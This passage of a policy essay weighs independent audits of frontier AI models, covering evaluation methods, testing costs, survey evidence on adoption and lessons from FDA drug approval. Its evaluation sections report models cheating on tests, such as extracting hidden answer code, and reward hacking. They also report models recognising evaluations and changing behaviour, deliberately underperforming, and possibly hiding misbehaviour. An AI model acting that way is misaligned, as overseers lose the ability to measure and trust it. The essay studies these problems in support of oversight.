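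Across several GPT-5 releases, Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a set of deliberately difficult prompts in 13 cases where a problem had become at least 1.5 times more or less common. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 cases, and the prompts did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that each problem would stay as common as in the previous model worked about as well overall as the simulation, because many rates hardly changed. In the largest error, the researchers predicted calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but it occurred in 35.2. They attribute most errors of this size to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to reduce.

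Rare behaviour also takes a lot of testing to find. If a fault appears in one reply out of every 100,000, testers need about 300,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A product that gives 100 million replies a day would show it 1,000 times daily. Developers have enough old conversations to test at that scale, but outside assessors usually don't. Predictions from public collections of conversations were weaker but still informative, so assessors could do some of this testing without the developer's data.

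Sometimes a developer learns what to test only after something goes wrong. OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after several incidents, and turned the failures into new tests. Models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely in real use. An audit at public release would benefit from this experience only if the developer shared its incident reports with the auditor.

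### When the model cheats

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rules. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

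| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reliable at this length |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The middle estimate is too uncertain to help much, because excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. Its upper limit is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

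Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer, who wants the work done properly, but it could understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success is more likely to overstate that ability. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

METR nevertheless concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI's abilities. Both are reasonable evidence, but METR relied partly on the developer's own results when an independent measurement would have been most valuable.

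METR also found it reassuring that the model misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported incidents, because OpenAI would then probably notice worse ones too. METR would become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. An assessor would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether a model had improved or was hiding its misbehaviour, and an ordinary pre-release test doesn't provide that access.

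AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked for cheating on its hacking tests had tried it at least some of the time, so GPT-5.6 Sol isn't unusual in having cheated. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than others. When AISI asked the models about it afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning traces often didn't mention the cheating, so an assessor can't rely on the traces alone to detect it.

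AISI therefore has people review transcripts by hand before it publishes any measurement of a model's abilities. This makes the results more trustworthy but slower to produce. If the developer has already fixed the launch date, the assessor may have to choose between checking for cheating and running more tests.

### When the model recognises the test

Models' ability to recognise when they are being tested is a growing problem. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that, in tests AISI ran for Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But the model mentioned the possibility of a test in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. This gap doesn't prove that Opus 4.6 was hiding anything, because a model may be able to recognise a test without thinking about it at the time. Still, an assessor who only counts such remarks could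 badly underestimate the problem.

To get around this, Anthropic uses interpretability tools, which look for signs of what a model is processing internally. In 43% of the conversations from its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, these tools indicated that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure was between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made it better or worse.

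A small experiment on a related model suggests the effect can be large. When a blogger gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut, the model took it 34% of the time. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. These figures come from one set-up and a couple of days' work, and peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, calls them very tentative.

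Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied AI agents that run into a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for substantially improved its score if the explanation was right, and lowered it if the explanation was wrong.

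These findings are more consistent than they first appear, because the line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also stated what the benchmark measured. An agent may try to get past a restriction if it believes the test measures persistence, but stop if it believes the test measures obedience. Knowing how often a model suspects a test is not enough to correct its score; assessors also need to know what the model thinks the test is for.

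To make tests harder to recognise, AISI built a detailed imitation of the software that developers use to run Claude on coding tasks. When it ran ordinary coding work through this imitation, the most accurate model distinguished the result from real use only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But Souly and colleagues report that all the models still judged the sabotage scenarios to be more test-like than real use. That may be unavoidable, because few real employees give a model a task that offers it a chance to undermine safety research.

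Deployment simulation makes tests harder for models to recognise by starting from real conversations. In Williams and colleagues' study, models suspected a test about as often in the simulation as in real use. However, the method works best for common situations. To find out what a model would do with access to its own training code, an auditor has to invent a scenario, which is easier for the model to recognise as a test.

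Models can sometimes deliberately underperform when prompted to, according to AISI research described in CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). This underperformance could make a dangerous model look weaker than it is.

Developers are starting to let outsiders check their internal tests. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to have staff from Transluce, another outside assessor, work at its offices for six weeks. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, they will examine how well OpenAI's tests measure behaviour such as deception and manipulation. This could be more useful than having another assessor run the same tests, particularly if Transluce can publish the weaknesses it finds.

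### Saturated tests and rising costs

The format of a test can hide a real improvement. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a test of practical virology, the same as the older o1. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that both models had reached the highest score the easier version could measure. An auditor who saw only the first result might have concluded that o3 needed no new safeguards for biology.

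On many hacking tests, a high score might show only that the model has practised the questions. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a public benchmark, companies may be training on it. Cisco built its own benchmark for its security models because it had no better way to measure their abilities.

Harder and more realistic tests cost more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard project spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine benchmarks. A single run of one benchmark, GAIA, can cost $2,829. Researchers have made older question-and-answer tests 100 to 200 times cheaper by keeping only the most informative questions. They have made tests of AI agents at most 2 to 3.5 times cheaper, because even one question can require a long series of actions.

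A single run of a test can be misleading, but repeating every test multiplies the cost. On a customer-service benchmark, an agent passed 60% of tasks on a single run but only 25% eight times in a row. If its chance of passing had been 60% on every task, it would have passed fewer than 2% of them eight times in a row (0.6⁸), so it was probably reliable on some tasks and erratic on others. A hospital would want to know which tasks an agent does reliably, and a single score can't show that.

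Running the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000, or roughly $36,000 per model. That is too much for many university groups, but modest compared with the $300,000–600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a limited audit. Hugging Face argues that assessors could save money by publishing detailed results in a common format, so that other teams don't have to pay for the same runs. The company has some interest in the idea because it hosts a collection of such results, but sharing results would help small assessors most.

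Spending more doesn't guarantee a better measurement. On one benchmark of web tasks, an agent that cost $1,577 to test scored 40%, while another that cost $171 scored 42%. In the original version of the customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. Repeating that test eight times would have made the score more precise, but the test would still have given credit for doing nothing.

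### When tests overstate the danger

Weak tests can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its scores on chemistry and biology benchmarks only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests, and on the other three the difference was small enough that it might have been chance. A reader could easily conclude from this that Gemini would give a beginner something like an expert's help in the laboratory.

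Reed and colleagues note that the comparison is slightly unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did. A larger problem is that making a biological weapon takes practical skill. A model might be able to explain why a cell culture failed and still be of little use to someone who can't describe what went wrong.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested practical skill directly through a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked on biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models, the same generation as Gemini 2.5 Pro, made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

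A trial of this size can miss a fairly large effect. If it had two equal groups and 10% of the novices without AI completed the tasks, AI would have had to raise that rate to about 28% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A rise from 10% to 15% would probably have gone unnoticed, although it would matter a great deal if the task were making a weapon. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a smaller one, and it can't establish the safety of the much more capable models released since.

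Even so, it suggests that beating experts on a written test is a poor threshold for deciding a model is dangerous. Companies reasonably added biology safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, since a mistake could be catastrophic. But safeguards also block some legitimate work, so a model released on time is still less useful to a biologist whose harmless questions it refuses.

Hsu and Arnesen's results raise a similar concern about behavioural tests. If agents handle restrictions worse in tests than in real use, a developer could hold back a model for a fault that customers would rarely see. The developer could reduce this risk by comparing its last model's test results with that model's behaviour after release, but the comparison would be a less reliable guide to a model with new abilities.

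Better evidence on biology takes longer to collect. Hong and colleagues published their trial in February 2026, after developers had replaced the models it tested. Running a trial like this before every release would add months to each one. A developer could instead run one every year or two, give the same models the usual written tests, and compare the results to decide what written-test score should count as a warning. Developers would also need to commit to that score in advance. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, concretely specified what result would prove its conclusion wrong.

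## Whether buyers deploy more when systems have been checked

To find out whether audits increase adoption, researchers would ideally offer an audited model to one group of hospitals and an unaudited one to a similar group, then count how many in each group deployed it. Nobody seems to have done this. The strongest evidence comes from experiments that compare people who see a certificate with people who don't, but the participants were mostly members of the public making hypothetical choices. Surveys cover the organisations that buy AI systems, but they record only what managers say, and companies that sell testing or governance tools paid for many of them. Insurers' practices and companies' accounts of their own reviews are weaker evidence still.

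### Experiments with certificates

Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, asked 302 Swiss adults how willing they would be to use AI for a low-stakes purpose, such as planning a route, and a high-stakes one, such as medical diagnosis. On a scale from 0 to 100, willingness averaged 72 for the low-stakes purpose and 53 for the high-stakes one. The researchers then described a label that companies earn by passing an outside audit on 35 criteria, and asked again. Trust and willingness to use AI rose for both purposes, but more for the high-stakes one.

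This fits the claim that audits matter most where mistakes are serious. But everyone in the survey saw the label, so some people may have raised their scores because they could tell what the researchers were testing. The high-stakes scores also had more room to rise. In separate interviews with 12 people, participants wanted to know who awarded the label, and some objected that it covered security and data protection but not how often the AI was right.

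*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments. The first had a comparison group but was small, with 128 people recruited through social media and direct messages, whose average age was 28. Across the three experiments, a simple label increased people's trust in the AI and their stated intention to use it, for both high- and low-stakes purposes. It also made people trust unlabelled systems less and want to use them less. Some of the extra demand for audited systems may therefore come from unaudited competitors, in which case total use would grow by less than sales of the audited systems.

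People's intentions may not match what they do with their money. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much to let an adviser invest. Some got an AI adviser with no information about checks. Others got one certified by TÜV, a German inspection company known for testing cars, or one mathematically proven to work correctly. A final group got a certified human adviser.

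| Adviser | Average trust, out of 5 | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information about checks | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, mathematically proven | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The differences between the three AI advisers were small enough to be chance, but the experiment could also have missed a useful effect. Given how much the answers varied, the certificate's true effect on the average investment could be anything from a fall of about €4,900 to a rise of about €10,400 (a fifth). The description warned that certification didn't ensure that the adviser worked correctly. An honest audit summary would carry a similar warning, which makes the result more relevant to audits.

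The adviser's record mattered much more. Participants' trust changed substantially when they learned that their imaginary investment had gained 10% or lost 3% a year. A bank that can try a model for six months may likewise learn more from its own results than from a certificate.

Who issues the certificate seems to matter too. An earlier preregistered study, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), found that seals generally didn't change people's trust in an AI system, but trust rose among those who trusted the issuer. Few buyers have heard of the small organisations that assess frontier models, so approval from those organisations may do little to raise buyers' trust at first.

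Audits can also find problems. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people, some of whom saw a warning that the AI tended to flatter its users. The warning slightly reduced their trust in the AI and their interest in using it again, by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them. If consumers respond this weakly to a direct warning, they probably won't punish a developer for a bad finding in a long report.

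None of these experiments tested professional buyers. Developers interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) tended to trust systems they had built themselves, and one saw no problem with trust, having chosen the model personally. An engineer in that position may not need a certificate, but the hospital's board and patients might, because they can't test the model themselves.

### What organisations say holds them back

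DataRobot's *The Unmet AI Needs Survey 2026* (2026) covers 413 practitioners and leaders in highly regulated industries. The obstacles it identifies are security, infrastructure, cost control, dependence on one supplier and the governance of AI agents. An outside audit could help with security and governance but not with the other three. For example, a bank that can't afford the computing power to run a model still can't deploy it after an audit. DataRobot sells software for building and governing AI agents, so it has an interest in which problems the survey emphasises.

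The DataRobot survey puts the average time to get an AI agent into production at 7.3 months. As estimated earlier, a full 20-weekday testing window would have delayed some recent releases by up to 18 days. An audit would make up for an 18-day delay if it shortened the customer's own work by about 8%. That seems plausible for a bank whose security team would otherwise start from nothing, but less so for a firm that spends most of the 7.3 months connecting the model to old databases.

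Much of the work does seem to be of this kind. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports on an October survey by the news site VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Among those whose company had replaced the model in a working application in the past year, 70% said it took a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and 36% said more than a month. A company can't learn from an audit of the new model which parts of its own application will stop working.

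Checks inside the buyer's company can also be the main limit on deployment. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 45% named code review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. But 47% said their organisation relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written. Companies short of reviewers may choose a faster check over a more independent one. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if readers think review is the bottleneck.

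### Systems that pass and then fail

Buyers have good reason to doubt that a system will work just because it passed a test. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) summarises several VentureBeat surveys. In the previous 12 months, roughly 42% to 52% of companies that test AI before release had shipped an agent or other feature that passed internal tests and later failed in production. The August figure was higher still.

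| Survey, 2026 | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 157 companies | A feature passed internal tests, then caused a failure that affected customers | 50% |
| July | All companies surveyed | The same | Just under half |
| August | Those among 140 respondents whose companies test before release | The same | 61% |
| October | Respondents who test before release | Failures slipped past testing | 42%, about half of which reached customers |

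The June figures come from VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), and the August figures from Plumb's *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (2026). The respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, so they may not be typical. Most of the apparent fall in the rate of failures that affected customers, from 61% in August to about 21% in October, must come from who answered or how the question was worded, because both surveys asked about the previous 12 months and the periods overlap by about ten months.

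The figures are easy to misread as the chance that a tested system fails. They count companies with at least one failure, and a company that ships more features has more chances to fail. If half of all companies had a failure, and each shipped the same number of features, the chance that any one feature passed and then failed would be:

| Features shipped in a year | Chance that each one fails after passing |
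|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 7% |
| 50 | 1.4% |

A pass might therefore be nearly worthless or fairly reliable, depending on how much these companies ship. The surveys also don't compare tested features with untested ones, which could fail far more often. They cover companies' own tests, and an independent audit might catch more faults. It might also miss the same ones, if the problem is that agents are as erratic as the one on the customer-service benchmark. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found that agents' reliability has improved only slightly over 24 months.

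Some buyers became more cautious. Among companies that deploy autonomous agents, the share expecting to keep human approval for changes to live systems rose from 20% in July to 42% in August, Plumb reports. Yet use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools also rose, from 31% to 59%. These companies wanted more assurance, but many sought it from their own staff and from a model's developer. VentureBeat also asked which reliability investment would grow most, but outside audits weren't among the options, so we can't tell from the answers how many companies would pay for them.

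Bad experiences don't always make buyers more careful. In July, companies that had released an agent after a misleading test were the most likely to remove people from the approval process, according to VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*. This may be because companies with the most agents have more failures and more to gain from automation.

### Singapore's pilot and the British roadmap

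In February 2025 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit owned by a government agency, launched a pilot that paired 17 organisations deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The organisations came from ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Every application had to be in use or heading for release, and the testers had to examine the whole application as well as the model inside it.

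AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that most deployers cared about accuracy and robustness, compliance with the rules for their particular use, and harmful content. These concerns are quite different from the biological and cyber risks that assessors of frontier models mostly examine. Testers rarely used standard benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in applications open to the public. They had to build most of the test data for each application and needed human experts at every stage. This work makes it harder for one audit to replace hundreds of separate checks, as in the earlier example of the 200 hospitals.

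Participants wanted more consistent results. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* summarises one aim as "same system, two testers = same outcome", and some participants asked for accreditation of testers. A buyer can't learn much from a pass if another firm might have failed the same system. One tester, Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval, complained about the cost and complexity of testing for organisations without large security budgets. Accreditation would benefit testing firms if it brought them customers, but cheaper and more consistent tests would also help buyers.

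The pilot didn't measure whether testing led to more deployment. The AI Verify Foundation started from the belief that hospitals, banks and governments need more reliable applications before they can use AI at scale. But all the participants had already deployed their application or planned to, so the pilot didn't include organisations too worried to start, which are the most relevant to that belief. Singapore has since made the pilot a permanent programme that aims to reduce barriers to adoption, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Comparing its participants with similar organisations that applied later would show whether it succeeds.

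The British government makes much the same case in its 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, which presents independent checks as a way to give organisations the confidence to adopt AI and as an industry Britain could lead. Both governments' reasoning is sensible, but it is a prediction about how buyers will behave, and both governments also want their countries' testing firms to grow.

### Insurance and faster internal reviews

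Some insurers exclude AI-related harm, but policies tied to AIUC-1, the AI Underwriting Company's standard for AI agents, require an audit. Forrester's *please test your ai agents like at all* recommends the standard to readers who want to know how AI governance commonly fails.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm expects to gain $200,000 a year from an agent but faces a 1% chance of a $10 million claim that would bankrupt it. It won't deploy the agent uninsured. If an insurer charges $130,000 and requires a $40,000 audit, the firm comes out $30,000 ahead and deploys it. If the audit costs $80,000, the firm would lose $10,000, so it doesn't. The audit requirement could therefore increase deployment or prevent it, depending on the audit's price.

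No published figures seem to show how many organisations deployed AI because an audit allowed them to insure it. It is also unclear how many firms whose policies exclude AI keep using it without cover. The AI Underwriting Company benefits if buyers see certification as necessary, so its sales figures would need careful reading.

Companies' accounts of their internal reviews are more about speed than trust. In *Governance isn't the brake, it's the engine*, Barbara Sondag, a lawyer at the software company Intuit, describes replacing case-by-case decisions about data with standard rules that software applies automatically. She reports that this made reviews of low-risk cases 80% faster. A ten-day review would then take two days, but the launch would come sooner only if the review was holding it up.

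This is a good argument for starting checks early and automating the easy ones. It isn't evidence that an outside audit speeds anything up, because Intuit was speeding up an existing review, and difficult cases may take as long as before. Sondag also thinks that showing customers exactly where their data went helps win contracts, which is closer to the claim that checks increase adoption. She gives no figures, however, and she has an interest in the programme's success because she runs it.

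### Deployment without independent audits

The strongest evidence against the adoption claim is that many organisations have deployed AI without much testing of any kind. In a study of 101 US managers by the testing company QualiZeal and HFS Research, 57% of companies were running generative AI in production but only 15% had a purpose-built approach to testing it, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *57% of Enterprises Deploy GenAI, but Just 15% Have Purpose-Built AI Testing* (2026). QualiZeal has a commercial interest in selling testing to the other companies, but its figures also suggest that many of those companies didn't consider purpose-built testing essential.

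Larger surveys also found that buyers have deployed AI systems despite being worried about them. In one, over half of 3,600 decision-makers had AI that could act on its own, although 87% saw a gap in how their organisations approved and controlled it (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). In another, 62% of IT professionals used AI agents to diagnose outages, while 56% couldn't measure the quality of the agents' output (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*).

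Buyers may be willing to deploy unaudited systems partly because they can withdraw them later. The messaging company Sinch found that 74% of large enterprises had rolled back AI agents, yet 98% were increasing their investment in AI, according to *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*. If a retailer can switch off a bad customer-service agent in an afternoon, it has little reason to wait for an audit.

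A hospital can't undo a missed diagnosis by switching off the model. This is the best reason to think that audits increase adoption more in high-stakes uses, and the Swiss survey gives that view some support. For general uses, companies don't seem to need audits before they deploy, though audits might still influence which product they choose. Even for high-stakes uses, the evidence is far from showing that audits cause hospitals or banks to deploy more. Regulators already decide whether some medical AI can go on sale, so for those products a hospital may care more about official approval than about a voluntary audit.

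High-stakes buyers also change their systems often. According to Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), 70% of the regulated enterprises surveyed rebuilt the software behind their AI agents at least every three months. Cleanlab sells tools for catching AI errors, so it benefits if customers think their systems are unstable. If the figure is roughly right, a bank that relied on an annual audit of its whole application would spend most of the year using an unaudited version.

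## What happened in other markets where products are checked first

Economists have studied US drug approval for more than fifty years, long enough to see what happened when the checks became stricter and, later, faster. There is much less evidence on checks on self-driving cars, the EU's AI Act and China's registration of chatbots, but these apply to AI itself.

### Drug approval and the "drug lag"

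Before 1962, a US company could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided within 180 days that the company hadn't shown it to be safe. After reports that the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects in Europe alarmed the American public, Congress removed the time limit and required companies to prove that each drug was effective as well as safe. OpenAI's plan for frontier models would work in a similar way to the pre-1962 rule.

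The average number of new drugs with new active ingredients fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70, according to Peltzman (1973), *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. Peltzman used earlier trends in prescriptions and spending on doctors to predict how many there would have been without the law. The prediction was about 41 a year, so the law seemed to explain the whole fall.

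A comparison with Britain, which didn't adopt the law, suggests a somewhat smaller effect. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54%, compared with the 66% that Peltzman's model implies for the later period. Peltzman thinks the British comparison understates the effect, because British firms also wanted to sell in America and may have dropped drugs that weren't worth testing to American standards.

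Peltzman estimated that patients lost far more from the good drugs the law kept off the market than they saved by not buying useless ones. He put the net cost at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. His estimate leaves out safety, so it doesn't show whether the law was worthwhile overall.

In *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag*, Wardell (1974) found that Britain suffered more harm from new drugs than the United States, but that this harm was a very small part of the total from all drugs, and that British patients gained from getting useful drugs sooner. He concluded that Britain had probably benefited on balance from a more permissive policy combined with closer monitoring after release. Britain's lead in new drugs persisted. A University of Rochester team reported in Regulation's *Rx* (1979) that, in nine areas of medicine, three to four times as many new drugs had become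 available only in Britain as only in the United States.

This is the strongest evidence from the four markets that checks before sale can reduce the number of products as well as delay them. However, most of the burden came from the trials that companies had to run. According to Grabowski and Wang, in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, by the late 1980s a typical drug took more than 12 years to get from the laboratory to approval, and the FDA's review took 2.6 of them. An instant review would therefore have saved only about a fifth of that time.

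### Paying for more reviewers

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs. In return, the agency agreed to act on 90% of the most promising applications within six months and 90% of the rest within 12 months, which it later shortened to 10 months. If the agency missed a deadline, the drug still couldn't go on sale without approval. By 2004 the fee for an application was $573,500, close to the top of the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a limited AI audit.

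The fees paid for many more reviewers. Their number rose 77%, from about 1,300 in 1993 to 2,300 in 2001, according to *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Over the same period, the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months to 14. Approval times were already falling before the fees, however. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2004) estimates that without the law they would have fallen from 24.2 months in 1991 to 20.4 in 2002. They actually fell to 14.2, so the law accounts for roughly two-thirds of the improvement, most of it in the first five years.

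It's hard to tell how much of this came from the extra staff and how much from the targets. The extra staff probably mattered a lot, since even one extra team greatly shortened the wait in the earlier waiting-line example. But after 1998, the median approval time for standard drugs with new active ingredients went back up, from about 13 months to 20.

Speeding up reviews also created problems for the FDA. GAO found that reviewers had more work and less time for training, and that staff in most of the scientific jobs involved left more often than their counterparts elsewhere in government. The law also required the FDA to keep up its own spending on drug reviews, so its other work, such as regulating food and medical devices, got a smaller share of the budget. If CAISSI (formerly CAISI) charged developers for reviews, its research could also end up with a smaller share of its budget.

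By 2001 companies were paying about half the cost of FDA drug reviews. An auditor paid by its clients can lose them to a more lenient auditor, but a drug company can't take its application to another FDA. It can still press Congress for faster review targets when the fees come up for renewal, so paying the fees may give companies influence over how quickly the FDA reviews drugs, even if not over whether it approves them.

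### Whether faster reviews made drugs less safe

Researchers have disagreed about this for decades, partly because so few drugs are bad enough to withdraw. Most of the evidence comes from comparing drugs approved before and after the fees began. In a 2008 study that he later corrected, Daniel Carpenter of Harvard instead looked at drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the revised figures. The table also includes a count by the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, reported in Pharm Exec's *Study shows faster approval does not affect safety*, and a later study, described in Pharma Manufacturing's *Study suggests that PDUFA's expedited process encourages approval of dangerous drugs*.

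| Source | Outcome | Comparison group | Faster or later group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Withdrawal for safety | 3.10% (eight years before the fees) | 3.47% (eight years after) |
| GAO | Withdrawal for safety | 1.56% (approved 1993–96) | 5.34% (approved 1997–2000) |
| Tufts | Withdrawal for safety | 3.2% (approved in the 1980s) | 3.5% (approved in the 1990s) |
| Pharma Manufacturing | Severe warning or withdrawal | 21.2% (before the fees) | 26.7% (after) |
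| Carpenter | Severe warning or withdrawal | 5% (not near a deadline) | 15% (just before a deadline) |

Every comparison suggests more harm, but some differences are tiny. At the 1980s withdrawal rate, companies would have withdrawn 10 of the 311 drugs approved in the 1990s instead of 11. The FDA objected that GAO's four-year comparison relied on too few withdrawals and that its eight-year comparison showed no real increase.

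Carpenter's result is harder to dismiss as chance, because the 10-point difference between its groups of 88 and 226 drugs has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 18 points. But the FDA may have taken longer to review the drugs that worried it most, in which case those drugs would have caused more problems even without a deadline.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) also found that decisions clustered shortly before deadlines, in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute the study's analysis of drug safety in *Time Enough for Safety*. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, so both sides had a reputation to defend. Even if the deadlines did no harm, the clustering supports the earlier worry about rushed AI reviews under OpenAI's plan.

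Grabowski and Wang studied reports of serious side effects from drugs launched between 1992 and 2002. They found no link between the length of the FDA's review and the number of reports, after allowing for other differences between the drugs. Drugs that were more novel had more reports, and so did drugs that had been sold for less time in other countries before reaching the United States. American regulators had apparently learned from problems that foreign patients had already experienced.

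More staff could make a review both faster and better, which may be why the researchers found no link. Some side effects are also too rare for any review to find, because even the largest trials before approval usually include only several thousand people and normally miss side effects that occur in one patient in 1,000.

Faster reviews could have been worthwhile even if they let more bad drugs through. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimate that faster access saved 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000. The 56,000 figure leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with a new warning, but the lowest estimate of the benefit is more than three times as large.

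### Approving updates to medical AI in advance

The FDA has to approve many changes to a product as well as the product itself, which is a particular problem for software. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues found a median review time of 162 days for the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 (*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 2025). At that speed, a company that had to finish one review before starting the next could update its product only about twice a year.

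The FDA now lets a company include a list of planned changes, called a predetermined change control plan, in its original application. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the company should describe each change, how it will develop and test the change, and what effect the change could have. Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that the company can then make those changes without a new application for each one.

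Fibresolve, an AI system that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease from scans, has already used such a plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, tested the old and new versions on the same 300 patients. The new version, which also uses a patient's age, sex and lung capacity, detected 44.6% of cases, compared with 41.0% for the old one. It correctly ruled out the disease in 88.0% of the other patients, up from 86.6%. These gains could be due to chance, and several of the researchers work for the company that makes Fibresolve. But the plan required only that the new version meet the original minimum standards and not be much worse than the old one.

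"Not much worse" meant the researchers had to rule out a fall of more than 10 percentage points. Small losses could therefore add up over several updates, until the system reached the original minimum of detecting more than 30% of cases. A plan for a frontier model could avoid this by comparing every update with the first approved version.

Such a plan could cover a cheaper variant of a model or a change to one of its filters. The developer might agree in advance to repeat certain biology and hacking tests, and to ask for a new audit only if the update scored above a set level. This would have suited OpenAI's frequent updates to its GPT-6 models, but it would not have covered a new generation. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that the FDA's plans don't give blanket permission for new intended uses,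 for systems that keep learning on their own, or for replacing the model without restriction.

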